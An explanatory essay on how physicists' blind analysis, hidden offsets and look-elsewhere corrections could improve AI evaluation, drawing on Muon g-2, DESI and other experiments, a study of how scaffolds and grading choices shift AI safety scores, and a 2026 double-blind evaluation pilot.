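# What blind analysis and look-elsewhere corrections from physics could teach AI evaluation

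## What evaluators choose, and how the choices move results

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system a batch of tasks, grade its responses and report a score. Developers publish scores to show that a new model beats the last one. Developers, outside researchers and government institutes also use scores to judge whether a model is safe to release. Producing a score involves dozens of decisions, and the people who make them often know what score they would like to see.

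Experimental physicists have long had this problem with their own measurements and have developed practices to guard against it. In a blind analysis, they settle their choices before seeing the result. They secretly add fake signals to real data to test whether a search would find a real one. They correct for the look-elsewhere effect, the increased chance of a striking fluctuation when a search covers many places. They also agree in advance how strong the evidence must be to claim a discovery. How much of this could help AI evaluators depends first on how much freedom evaluators have in their choices and how far those choices can move a score.

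### From model to score

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. Many of them describe two people and ask which one did something, without giving enough information to tell. The options are the two names and a third such as "not answerable", which is correct. A model that picks a name has guessed, perhaps from a stereotype.

An evaluator who wants a score from several hundred such items first chooses a model, including its version, provider and settings. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, had to discard 2,000 answers that should have come from Google's Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had supplied them. The evaluator then chooses the prompt, the text that goes to the model, and decides how to word the instructions, how to order the options, and whether to show options at all. The evaluator may also add a scaffold, software that gives the model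 tools, memory and repeated steps. Evaluators use the word elicitation for all the prompts, tools and effort used to draw out what a model can do.

A grader then marks the reply. The grader may be a person, a second language model, or a short program that looks for an answer letter. Llama 4, a model from Meta, tends to reason at length before it answers, and a program can mistake a letter in the reasoning for the answer. When Gringras had the program take the last valid answer in each reply, Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. Finally, the evaluator turns the grades into a score, which requires a rule for replies that the grader cannot read. Under one scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro lost 1.6 points when these replies counted as failures and gained 0.6 points when they were left out.

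Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as write working code, while safety tests measure what it tends to do, such as refuse a dangerous request, flatter the user or fall back on a stereotype. A developer hopes for a high score in coding and so has good reason to try a better prompt. On a test of dangerous capability, such as breaking into computers, the developer hopes for a low score, and a half-hearted attempt to elicit the capability will produce one. Gringras adds that a quirk of format in a capability test may only shift a model's place on a leaderboard, while in a safety test it can change whether the model is judged biased at all.

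### How much of a score is chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. What evaluators want to know is the model's average over the whole pool, and the score on any one draw will miss it by some amount. If $p$ is the score as a fraction and $n$ the number of independent right-or-wrong questions, the typical size of the miss, the standard error, is

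$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 500} \approx 0.0205$, or about 2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from 66% to 74%.

Another way to express the same uncertainty is to test a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. Suppose an older model's true rate is 65% and the new one is no better. The standard error is then 2.1 points, so a score of 70% is about 2.3 standard errors above 65%. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis, is about 1%. Physicists usually quote the distance in sigma instead, where one sigma is one standard deviation of a normal distribution. Barlow writes in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* that some experiments claim "evidence"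 at four sigma and "discovery" at five. Five sigma corresponds to a one-sided probability of about 1 in 3.5 million.

A p-value of 1% does not mean that the result has a 1% chance of being a fluke. That chance also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand. Even an *American Scientist* article on statistical errors made a version of this mistake in its second sentence. Gelman, one of its two authors, disowned the wording in *I didn’t say that! Part 2* (2014).

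The simple formula also fails when questions come in groups, as when a reading test asks several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage will miss them all, so the test holds less independent information than its question count would imply. For DROP, a reading test with such groups, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points with the simple formula and 1.34 with one that accounts for the grouping. Comparing two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. For two models scoring near 70% on 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 2.9 points. An evaluator can reduce it by comparing the models question by question, because models tend to miss the same questions.

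Many evaluators report scores without any measure of uncertainty. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, read ten highly cited computer-vision papers from 2016 to 2020 and found no such measure in any of them. That was a small survey with a single reader, but Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, still describes reporting a single accuracy figure per model as the dominant practice. He took a published table of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions, and corrected for the 36 pairwise comparisons among them. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were then indistinguishable from noise. He had only the overall scores, and a question-by-question comparison might have separated some of those pairs.

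### Why people stop looking for mistakes

Unlike sampling error, experimenter's bias has no formula. Roodman uses the term in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* for the unintended influence of earlier results or theoretical expectations on a measurement. The paper describes a simple way it can arise. A physicist has to choose a cut, a threshold that decides which recorded events count. Often a range of thresholds would give equally precise measurements but slightly different answers. A physicist who can see the answer while choosing may settle on the threshold that gives the expected value, without intending to cheat. The resulting shift can be as large as the statistical uncertainty.

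Barlow describes a second route, through debugging. Physicists extract a result and compare it with accepted theory and other experiments. If it disagrees, they look for a bug in the analysis, and they will probably find one. They fix it and compare again until the agreement is acceptable. Every bug they fix may be real, but because they stop once the result agrees, they fix the errors that push it away from the expected value and leave in place the ones that push it closer.

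Roodman's main evidence that this happens is a set of measurements of the ratio between the lifetimes of B mesons, a family of short-lived particles. Independent measurements should scatter around their average by roughly the size of their error bars. To check this, physicists divide each measurement's distance from the average by its error bar, square the result, and add up the squares. The total, called chi-square, should be about 13 for this set, which has 13 degrees of freedom, but it was 4.5. Chance alone gives a total that low only 1.5% of the time, so the measurements agree suspiciously well.

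This does not prove bias. Results with a probability of 1.5% do occur, and Roodman doesn't say how many other averages he could have shown. Among a hundred unbiased averages, one or two would show agreement this close by chance. Error bars that are too wide would produce the same pattern, and Barlow complains that physicists inflate uncertainties they have not properly evaluated and call the result "conservative". Nor can anyone identify a biased measurement, since each one lies close to the average, where a good measurement should lie. The case for bias rests on seeing such patterns repeatedly. Barlow, for example, mentions published values of particle properties that drifted a long way over the years without ever moving by more than one standard deviation at a time.

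AI evaluators debug in much the same way. If a model scores 20 points below expectations, they will read the logs and may well find a broken tool or a misread answer, but they have less reason to look when the score is what they hoped for.

### One analysis, many paths

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices in a study, such as what to exclude or how to score, that can change its result. Researchers can exploit them crudely by running many versions of the analysis and publishing the best one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that researchers can go wrong even without doing this.

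A researcher with data $y$ who fixes the full set of analysis choices $\phi$ beforehand computes the test $T(y;\phi)$, and the p-value has its usual meaning. A researcher who fishes for a result computes $T(y;\phi_j)$ for many different $j$ and reports the best one. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute $T(y;\phi(y))$, a single test with choices that depended on the data.

Choosing what to test after seeing the data can raise the false-positive rate, even if the researcher runs only one test. Suppose a study has two separate groups of subjects and there is no effect in either. The researcher sees a larger difference in one group, thinks of a sensible reason to focus on it, and tests only that group, using the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is significant whenever either group would have passed, which happens with probability $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, nearly double the intended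 5%. With five groups to choose from, the probability is about 23%.

Researchers can make these choices without noticing them. Two psychology papers from 2013 studied women at different points of the menstrual cycle. One, on shirt colour, compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. The other, on voting intentions, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Both found a significant result, and either rule could pass for standard practice in the field. When Gelman and Loken criticised such work, researchers replied that they had tested one hypothesis, drawn from earlier literature. Gelman and Loken accept this but say it misses the point, because one scientific hypothesis fits many statistical ones, such as an effect in men only, in women only, or in everybody.

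It is fair to fault researchers for what they would have done with data they never saw, because a p-value depends on it. A p-value is the share of imaginary repetitions in which a result this strong would turn up by chance, and that share depends on what the researcher would have done in each repetition. Gelman and Loken concede that the problem fades when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. This should reassure AI evaluators somewhat, since they can often run thousands of questions.

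Machine learning has its own questionable practices, bad habits that fall short of fraud, and a larger sample fixes few of them. Some are forms of contamination, in which information from the test reaches the model because test questions appear in the training data or developers keep tuning after seeing the test score. Others are forms of cherrypicking, as when a team tries several prompts, random seeds or benchmark subsets and keeps the combination on which its own model wins, or spends far more time tuning its own model than the rival. A third kind is misreporting, such as leaving out error bars, burying poor benchmark results, or claiming that a model can "reason" on the basis of one narrow test. Some of these practices, such as under-tuning a competitor's prompt, can easily be innocent, but it is hard to pick the most flattering test software by accident after seeing the results. Nobody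 has established how common each practice is. The people who build a system have a motive to use these practices, because they usually grade it too and need it to win in order to publish or sell.

### How far the choices moved safety scores

To measure the effect of test conditions directly, Gringras tested six models as their providers served them in February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tasks came from four safety benchmarks: BBQ; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions; a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks that a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that only sound dangerous; and a set of opinion questions that test for sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe.

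The models answered these 2,617 items in four set-ups. In the first, the model received only the question. The second, ReAct, let it alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first could revise it once. The fourth, map-reduce, broke the question into sub-questions, sent each to a separate worker call and combined the replies. Gringras registered his hypotheses and main analysis in advance, along with a rule that differences within 2 points would count as negligible. After exclusions, he had 60,112 scored answers.

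Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with the plain question, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic stayed within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

A good part of the drop in safety scores under map-reduce came from a change in the test. Gringras traced what each call received and found that the workers almost never saw the answer options, so they were answering a different kind of question. When he put the options back on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Averaging across models also hid large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate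 of independent answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%.

He then tested format on its own by giving five of the models 220 items, each in two versions, with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | With options | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
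| AI factual recall (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (capability) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On sycophancy, the format even changed which model ranked first, from GPT-5.2 with answer options to Claude Opus 4.6 without them. Some benchmarks contributed few items (TruthfulQA only 30), and a program graded one format while a language model judged the other, so the differences reflect the whole procedure and cannot show which format is closer to the truth. Adding more questions would shrink the standard error for each format but would not remove the difference between formats.

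Gringras also tested whether his conclusions held under other defensible analyses. His plan listed 29 researcher degrees of freedom. The main check varied three of them (which benchmarks to include, which models to include and what to do with unreadable replies), giving 18 combinations. Map-reduce looked harmful in all 18, with the odds of a safe answer between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds with the plain question. A wider check varied nine choices in 384 combinations. Of the 256 that included map-reduce, 233 showed a significant loss. The main analysis had also found a small loss from ReAct, but this result depended more on the choices made. ReAct's effect was significant in 12 of the 18 combinations, and in at least two of those it was a gain, so a researcher could have honestly reported harm, benefit or no significant effect.

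The same happened with the more ambitious question of whether one overall safety score would rank models reliably if someone used different benchmarks and scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated reliability was 0.25 in the main analysis, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0 on the data before exclusions.

The choice of scoring method did the most to create false findings. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by keywords instead of using the language-model judge specified in the registered plan. When Gringras switched to the judge, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be artefacts, reversals or exaggerations. For example, the rate at which map-reduce workers seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. He also acknowledges as a weakness that he built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of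 the six models tested. The map-reduce result holds without that model, at 5.6 points, but someone ought to repeat it with different software.

The most instructive error came from a side experiment with commercial agent software, in which two products, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, scored 48 points apart on the same test of factual recall. The scoring program was looking for a single capital letter, and it counted the pronoun "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that..." as an answer. The bug did not affect CrewAI's replies, which were typically one character long, while those from the Agents SDK averaged 765 characters. Once Gringras restricted the program to valid answer letters, the gap fell to 15 points, which he attributes to how the two products format their replies. In the same experiment, no model ever chose "unknown" on BBQ because the software had left the options out of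 the prompt. Before Gringras noticed the omission, the result looked like a dramatic rise in bias. Both findings had a plausible explanation, and he caught the errors by reading the prompts and raw replies, which re-analysing the scores would not have led him to do.

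## How physicists hide a result until the analysis is finished

Gringras already knew the scores when he found those bugs. In a blind analysis, physicists look for such mistakes while the result is still hidden. Then they freeze the analysis and reveal the result, a step they call unblinding.

Medical researchers do something similar in double-blind trials, where neither patients nor clinicians know who received the treatment. Patients are kept unaware because their expectations can affect the outcome. Physics experiments have no such participants, so physicists only need to hide the result from themselves.

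In 1933 Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass with an apparatus in which the answer was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector. According to Roodman, Dunnington asked his machinist to choose an arbitrary angle around 340 degrees, completed the analysis without knowing the exact angle, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. A one-degree change in the angle changes the answer by about 0.3%, so Dunnington could see roughly where his result would fall, but not whether a small correction had brought it closer to the value he expected.

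### Hiding the events that could decide a search

In a search for a very rare process, a few events can decide the result. The E791 experiment looked for kaons, short-lived particles, that decay into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts no such decays, and the experiment could detect a rate as low as one in $10^{11}$. If the team could see a stray event or two that looked like background, it could probably find a reasonable cut, or selection rule, that removed them. Its upper limit on the decay rate would then be too low. A team hoping for a discovery could adjust the cuts until a small cluster of events stood out.

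The E791 physicists knew in advance where a real decay would appear. The muon and electron must together carry the mass and momentum of the kaon, so real decays fall in a small area on a plot of their combined mass against their momentum sideways to the kaon's path. The team hid the events in a box around that area. It could study all the events outside the box while it fixed the selection, the cuts and the estimate of the background inside. Then it looked inside the box.

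Roodman knows of no earlier use of the hidden signal box, which had become standard in rare-decay searches by the time he wrote. Physicists usually make the box somewhat larger than the region they expect to use, so that they can choose the region's final boundaries without having seen nearby events.

### Hiding the answer

A box is no help when every event contributes a little to the answer. KTeV, another kaon experiment, measured a quantity called $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$, which describes a slight difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. Theorists expected something between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. The team altered its fitting program so that it displayed only

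$$(\varepsilon'/\varepsilon)_{\text{hidden}} = \pm(\varepsilon'/\varepsilon) + C$$

A random-number generator had chosen both the constant $C$ and the sign, and the analysts knew neither.

If KTeV had added only a hidden constant $C$, its analysts would not have known the value, but they would have seen which way it moved. Randomly hiding the sign as well concealed the direction. Suppose the unblinded result is 0.0010, a new cut raises it to 0.0012, and $C$ is 0.0130. If the sign is positive, the displayed value rises from 0.0140 to 0.0142, and an analyst who knows the sign and hopes for a large result has a reason to like the cut. If the sign is negative, the displayed value falls from 0.0120 to 0.0118. An analyst who doesn't know the sign learns only that the cut moves the result by 0.0002, which helps in judging how stable the measurement is but not in pushing it toward a preferred value.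 The statistical error and the quality of the fit stay visible throughout. KTeV unblinded its result one week before announcing it.

Sometimes a plot gives the answer away even when the number is hidden. BABAR, an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, measured how differently B mesons and their antiparticles decay over time. Its physicists plotted the decays against $\Delta t$, the time between the decays of the two mesons in a pair, with one curve for the particles and one for the antiparticles. Anyone who saw the two curves could read off the rough size and sign of the asymmetry. The team therefore hid the fit result as KTeV had done, and also replaced the time axis with

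$$\Delta t_{\text{blind}} = \pm\, s\,\Delta t + \text{offset}$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for one kind of meson and $-1$ for the other. The factor $s$ flips one curve left to right. Because the two asymmetries are nearly equal and opposite, the flipped curve lies almost on top of the other. Each curve is also lopsided about $\Delta t = 0$, which would reveal the effect by itself, so the secret offset hides where zero is.

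The analysts could still look for problems in the disguised plots, but they could not draw the fitted curve over the data, because its smooth shape would have shown the asymmetry. They plotted the differences between the data and the fit instead. After the second round of the measurement, they realised they could have used something simpler, a single plot of both kinds of meson added together, which doesn't show the asymmetry.

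### Tuning on part of the data

None of these methods work for some measurements. To measure what share of particles decays in a particular way, physicists have to study the signal closely, which reveals how many signal events there are. Roodman suggests settling the analysis on a subsample and then applying it unchanged to the full data. If the subsample is too small, problems with the background may not show up, and if it is too large, the analysts have effectively seen the answer.

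In that version, the full data still include the part used for tuning. A stricter version discards that part. How much this matters depends on the size of the tuning sample. Suppose the sample is a fraction $f$ of the data, and the analysts' choices shift its result by one of its own standard errors. The full result then shifts by $\sqrt{f}$ of the full standard error, or about 0.32 standard errors if the sample is a tenth of the data. Discarding that tenth removes this bias and makes the error bar about 5% wider, which seems worthwhile when data are plentiful. In a search that expects one event or none, nobody will want to give up a tenth of the chance of seeing one.

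Roodman also suggests mixing an unknown amount of simulated data into the real data and removing it at the end. This resembles planting fake signals, but its only purpose is to hide the result.

### Muon g-2: a secret clock and five secret offsets

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab used hidden offsets at two levels. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. In the simplest theory, the magnet's strength, $g$, is exactly 2. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise $g$ slightly, and the experiment measured this excess as $a_\mu = (g-2)/2$. Undiscovered particles could change the excess too. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had found a value more than 3.5 standard deviations above the Standard Model prediction of the time, so the Fermilab physicists knew that everyone would compare their result with both the Brookhaven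 value and the prediction.

They stored muons in a magnetic ring, where the muon's magnetic axis slowly turns relative to its direction of travel. When muons decay they emit positrons, and the detectors count more high-energy positrons when the axis points forward. The count over time is roughly

$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{-t/\gamma\tau}\left[1 + A\cos(\omega_a t - \phi_0)\right]$$

The exponential describes the decay of the muons, which have an average lifetime in the ring of 64.4 microseconds. The cosine is a ripple of height $A$ and starting phase $\phi_0$. The physicists needed its frequency, $\omega_a$. To get $a_\mu$, they divide $\omega_a$ by a separate measurement of the magnetic field and multiply by constants known from other experiments.

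*Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (Albahri, Anastasi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the collaboration hid the true rate of the clock that timed its detectors when it collected its first data in 2018. The clock should have run at 40 MHz, but two Fermilab staff members from outside the collaboration set it somewhere between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz and kept the setting secret. If they chose 39.998 MHz, each tick lasted 50 parts per million longer than the analysts assumed, and every frequency came out 50 parts per million too high. The possible settings spanned 50 parts per million, while the gap between the Brookhaven value and the prediction was about 2.4 parts per million, so an analyst could not tell which of the two the new data favoured. To check that the clock was steady, the team compared it with a second clock that also ran at a secret rate.

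The clock affected all the teams in the same way, so they could still have compared results and let them drift towards one another. To prevent this, each team added its own secret offset in software. The team chose a phrase, which a standard program converted into a random offset of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction. The same phrase always produced the same offset, so a team could repeat its analysis for months and see how each change affected its result without learning the offset.

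*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri et al., 2025) reports the result from the last three years of data, about 70% of the total. Five teams reconstructed and fitted the data in different ways and produced twenty values of the frequency. Seven of these went into the final average, and the other thirteen served as cross-checks.

The unblinding had two stages. In the first, after each team had finished its analysis and estimated its errors, and others had reviewed the work, all the teams switched to a common offset whose value nobody knew. The clock frequency was still secret, so the teams could see how far apart their results were, but not how they compared with Brookhaven's result or with theory.

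*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams then swapped data sets that they had reconstructed by different methods, and each ran its own fit on the other's data. Where the results differed, they changed one procedure step by step into the other until they found the cause. They discovered that one group's fit had allowed a frequency in the correction for the beam's sideways oscillation to vary when it should have been fixed. Correcting this mistake moved that group's result by only a few parts per billion, compared with a statistical uncertainty of 114 parts per billion. According to the 2025 paper, two of the seven main analyses needed small repairs of this kind.

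The comparison can itself introduce bias, because a team whose value differs from the others will search harder for a bug than a team in the middle. This is the one-sided debugging that Barlow described. The common offset prevents the teams from adjusting their analyses to match theory, but not from adjusting them to match each other. The repairs here were too small for this to matter much. The teams also resampled the data 200 times to estimate how much their values should differ. The observed differences were about as large as expected, whereas artificial convergence would probably have made them smaller.

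The collaboration revealed the clock setting only after it had completed and frozen every part of the measurement. For the 2018 data, the physicists decided to publish before the setting was revealed, so they could not quietly hold back an unwelcome result. The final value has an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion and agrees with the Brookhaven measurement. It also agrees with the current theoretical prediction, because in 2025 theorists adopted a new consensus value based on a different method of calculation, although the methods still disagree. If the experimenters had adjusted their analysis until it matched the 2020 prediction, their result would have differed from the present one by more than 2 parts per million, or about 17 times its uncertainty.

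While working on the final data, the physicists found three corrections to results they had already published. One was for a slow drift in the detectors' response, another was for brief disturbances in the magnetic field, and the third fixed a sign error in part of a calculation. All three shifted the results in the same direction. Together they moved the 2018 result by 50 parts per billion and the 2019 and 2020 result by 98, nearly half the latter's total uncertainty. The collaboration settled the corrections before unblinding the new data. Otherwise, readers would have had to wonder whether the new result had influenced the corrections. However, the sign error had been published despite an earlier blind analysis involving several teams and a review.

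### DESI: an altered map of the universe

The Muon g-2 experiment hid one number, but the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, supplies a catalogue of galaxies to many different analyses. Adding an offset to the final result of one analysis would leave the others' results visible, so DESI's physicists alter the catalogue itself before the analysts receive it.

DESI measures redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, and converts it into a distance. Sound waves in the early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs at one separation. Physicists know this separation, so they can use it as a ruler to trace how the universe has expanded and so test theories of dark energy, the unknown cause of the expansion's acceleration.

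In *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme*, Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues (2024) say that a good scheme must preserve the statistical properties of the data so that checks still work, must be hard to undo by accident, and should disturb only the quantities of interest. They made a list of 1,000 possible universes with different kinds of dark energy and drew one at random. Their software converts each redshift into a distance as if that universe were the real one, then converts the distance back into a redshift using the standard model of cosmology. An analyst who measures the ruler in the altered catalogue finds it stretched or shrunk by an unknown amount.

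A second step shifts each galaxy according to the density of its surroundings, to hide how fast structures grow. A third step gives the galaxies extra weights to imitate or cancel a possible trace of the universe's first moments. None of these steps changes the galaxies' positions on the sky, because earlier photographic surveys had already revealed them.

The physicists also limited the alterations to at most 3% for the ruler and 10% for the growth rate, roughly the precision of measurements before DESI. Larger changes would have hidden more, but the altered catalogue has to resemble a universe that could exist, or a method that works on it might fail on the real catalogue. To check this, they applied the scheme to simulated catalogues and found that the analysis choices did not need to change after unblinding.

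*Validation of the DESI DR2 Measurements of Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (Andrade, Paillas and colleagues, 2025) used the same scheme on nearly three years of data, covering about 13.7 million galaxies and quasars. The team listed ten questions to settle before unblinding. For most of these, they compared the altered data with 25 simulated surveys and counted a check as passed if the data fell within the range of the simulations. "Reconstruction" in the table is a correction that partly reverses the movement of galaxies since the early universe.

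| Check before unblinding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Does the model fit as well as in the simulations? | Yes, after a change to the fitting range |
| Do the reconstruction settings suit the new data? | Yes |
| Does the result survive without corrections for image quality? | Yes |
| Is it stable across sky regions, brightness and mass? | Yes |
| Are the error bars similar to those in the simulations? | Yes |
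| Are results before and after reconstruction consistent? | Yes |
| Do fits to the simulations recover the known answer? | Yes; largest miss 2.46 sigma, limit 3 |
| Do two ways of measuring clustering agree? | Yes, within 0.5 sigma |
| Does the list of systematic errors need revising? | Revised before unblinding |
| Do two types of galaxy agree where they overlap? | Yes, within 1.66 sigma |

The first check shows how analysts can adjust their method to the data without being influenced by the result. With the original settings, the model fitted some of the data worse than it fitted any of the simulations. Andrade and colleagues suspected that it was no longer flexible enough at short distances for such precise data. They raised the shortest separation in the fit from about 240 to 290 million light-years. The fit improved, and the measured ruler hardly changed. They did alter the analysis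 until it passed, but they could not have chosen the change to favour one theory of dark energy.

Even if the data behave exactly like the simulations, they have a 2 in 26 chance, about 8%, of failing a comparison by being higher or lower than all 25. A sound analysis will therefore probably fail a few if it includes many comparisons. The simulations also span a wide enough range that a small fault can easily go unnoticed. The list makes it harder to stop checking when the answer looks right, but following it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

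Some calculations had to wait until after unblinding. The error bars, and the way errors in different measurements vary together, depend on how the real galaxies cluster, which the altered catalogue partly disguises. The team therefore recomputed them from the real catalogue. It had fixed the procedure beforehand, so only the input could change. After unblinding, the team also ran four tests it had planned in advance, including a comparison with an earlier survey, and did not use them to change the main analysis.

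### The dispute over blinding

Not all physicists welcomed these methods. BABAR's members had reservations before they made blinding their standard practice, and several objections still have force.

Hiding data can also hide problems with them. A faulty detector component could produce events that fall only inside the box, and nobody would notice until the box was opened. Physicists usually respond by hiding as little as possible. An offset hides the value of a measurement but leaves visible its error bar, the quality of the fit and the differences between parts of the data. Aguillard and colleagues, for instance, noticed that one stretch of muon data differed from the rest. They looked for a change in conditions that might explain it and kept the data in, even though this moved the result for those three years by 24 parts per billion.

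That reply works less well for a hidden box, where the concealed events are the evidence. If the box contains, for example, an unexpected burst of events from an electrical fault, the physicists should correct the fault rather than publish a false discovery because the rules forbid changes. They should also say that they made the correction after looking, and give the result with and without it. The correction may be right, but it no longer has the protection of blinding. Similarly, analysts who notice an unplanned pattern after unblinding should say when they found it, and can report it as something to test on new data.

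A second objection is that many searches have no obvious place to put a box. Physicists looking for a new particle of unknown mass scan a wide range for a bump in the number of events, and the bump could be anywhere. Roodman concedes this but adds that these searches may be the most vulnerable to bias, since several convincing bumps have turned out to be artefacts. He replies that physicists can sometimes estimate the background from other data and set their cuts before they look for bumps. They can't do this when they can only estimate the background from the range they are searching. Even when the method works, they still have to account separately for the number of places they searched.

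Blinding also takes time and effort. DESI's physicists had to design a scheme, test it on simulated universes, and recompute their error estimates at the end. Muon g-2 needed outsiders to guard a clock and a second clock to check the first. Its five teams probably required the most effort, but an experiment could reasonably want independent teams even if it hid nothing. Hiding a single number with a secret constant takes a few lines of code. BABAR's physicists found their precautions only a small complication, and later learned that some of them had been unnecessary. The effort seems easiest to justify when people have strong expectations and the analysis leaves them many choices. It is harder to justify for a routine measurement with a fixed procedure, because there is little left to bias.

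The objection I find hardest to answer would be that "blind" has no fixed meaning.

Each experiment decides what to hide and when to reveal it. BABAR unblinds when a wider analysis group or a review committee is satisfied, and DESI unblinds after completing a written list of checks. Protection against peeking varies too. A Muon g-2 analyst could in principle have run the software and printed the team's offset, and outsiders held only the clock setting. DESI designed its scheme to prevent accidental unblinding, not to stop someone determined to cheat.

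Practice is uneven, so readers learn little from the word "blind" alone, though a careful blind analysis still has value. A paper that calls its analysis blind should also report who held the secret, what the analysts could see, what had to happen before they looked at the result, and what they changed afterwards. Muon g-2 and DESI published most of this, which is why outsiders can judge the late changes to their analyses.

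## What could be hidden in an AI evaluation, and from whom

An evaluator who calls an AI test "blind" may mean any of four precautions, and a test can have one without the others.

| What evaluators hide | From whom | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions | The developer | Training or tuning a model on the questions |
| The model's weights | The evaluator | Theft of the model |
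| The model's name | The grader | Marking an answer by its author |
| The result | The analyst | Choosing the exclusions and scoring rules that give a preferred result |

Physicists use "blind analysis" only for hiding the result from the analyst. Hiding other parts of an evaluation still lets the analyst choose a method after seeing the result. A team could keep its questions secret, have no access to the models' weights (the numbers learned in training) and remove every model's name from the answers, then try three rules for handling timed-out tasks and publish the score it liked best.

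### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Outside evaluators usually test a commercial model through the developer's online service, so the developer's computers receive every question. Evaluators may object because the questions could end up in the next model's training data, or because some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are sensitive. They could ask for the weights and run the test on their own machines, but a developer that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training has good reason to refuse.

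Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this conflict with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. $P_E$ and $R_M$ are the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

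Each side needs something the other wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles. The testers gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes how Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without revealing their questions to the company or seeing the model's weights. AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to look for harmful content specific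 to Singapore.

The tests ran in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory. Even the company that owns the computer cannot read the key. The manufacturer also builds secret numbers into each chip, which let the chip sign a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, so users can check what will handle their data before they send any. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe seven steps:

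1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks for the signed hash and checks it.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
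5. Each uploads its private material and its code, with any secret passages blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Software confirms that the blacked-out passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever parties they have agreed on.

The non-profit OpenMined wrote PySyft, the software that coordinates these steps. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried out the method with public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology data set. In the 2026 pilot both sides used confidential material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses, and neither evaluator saw the weights.

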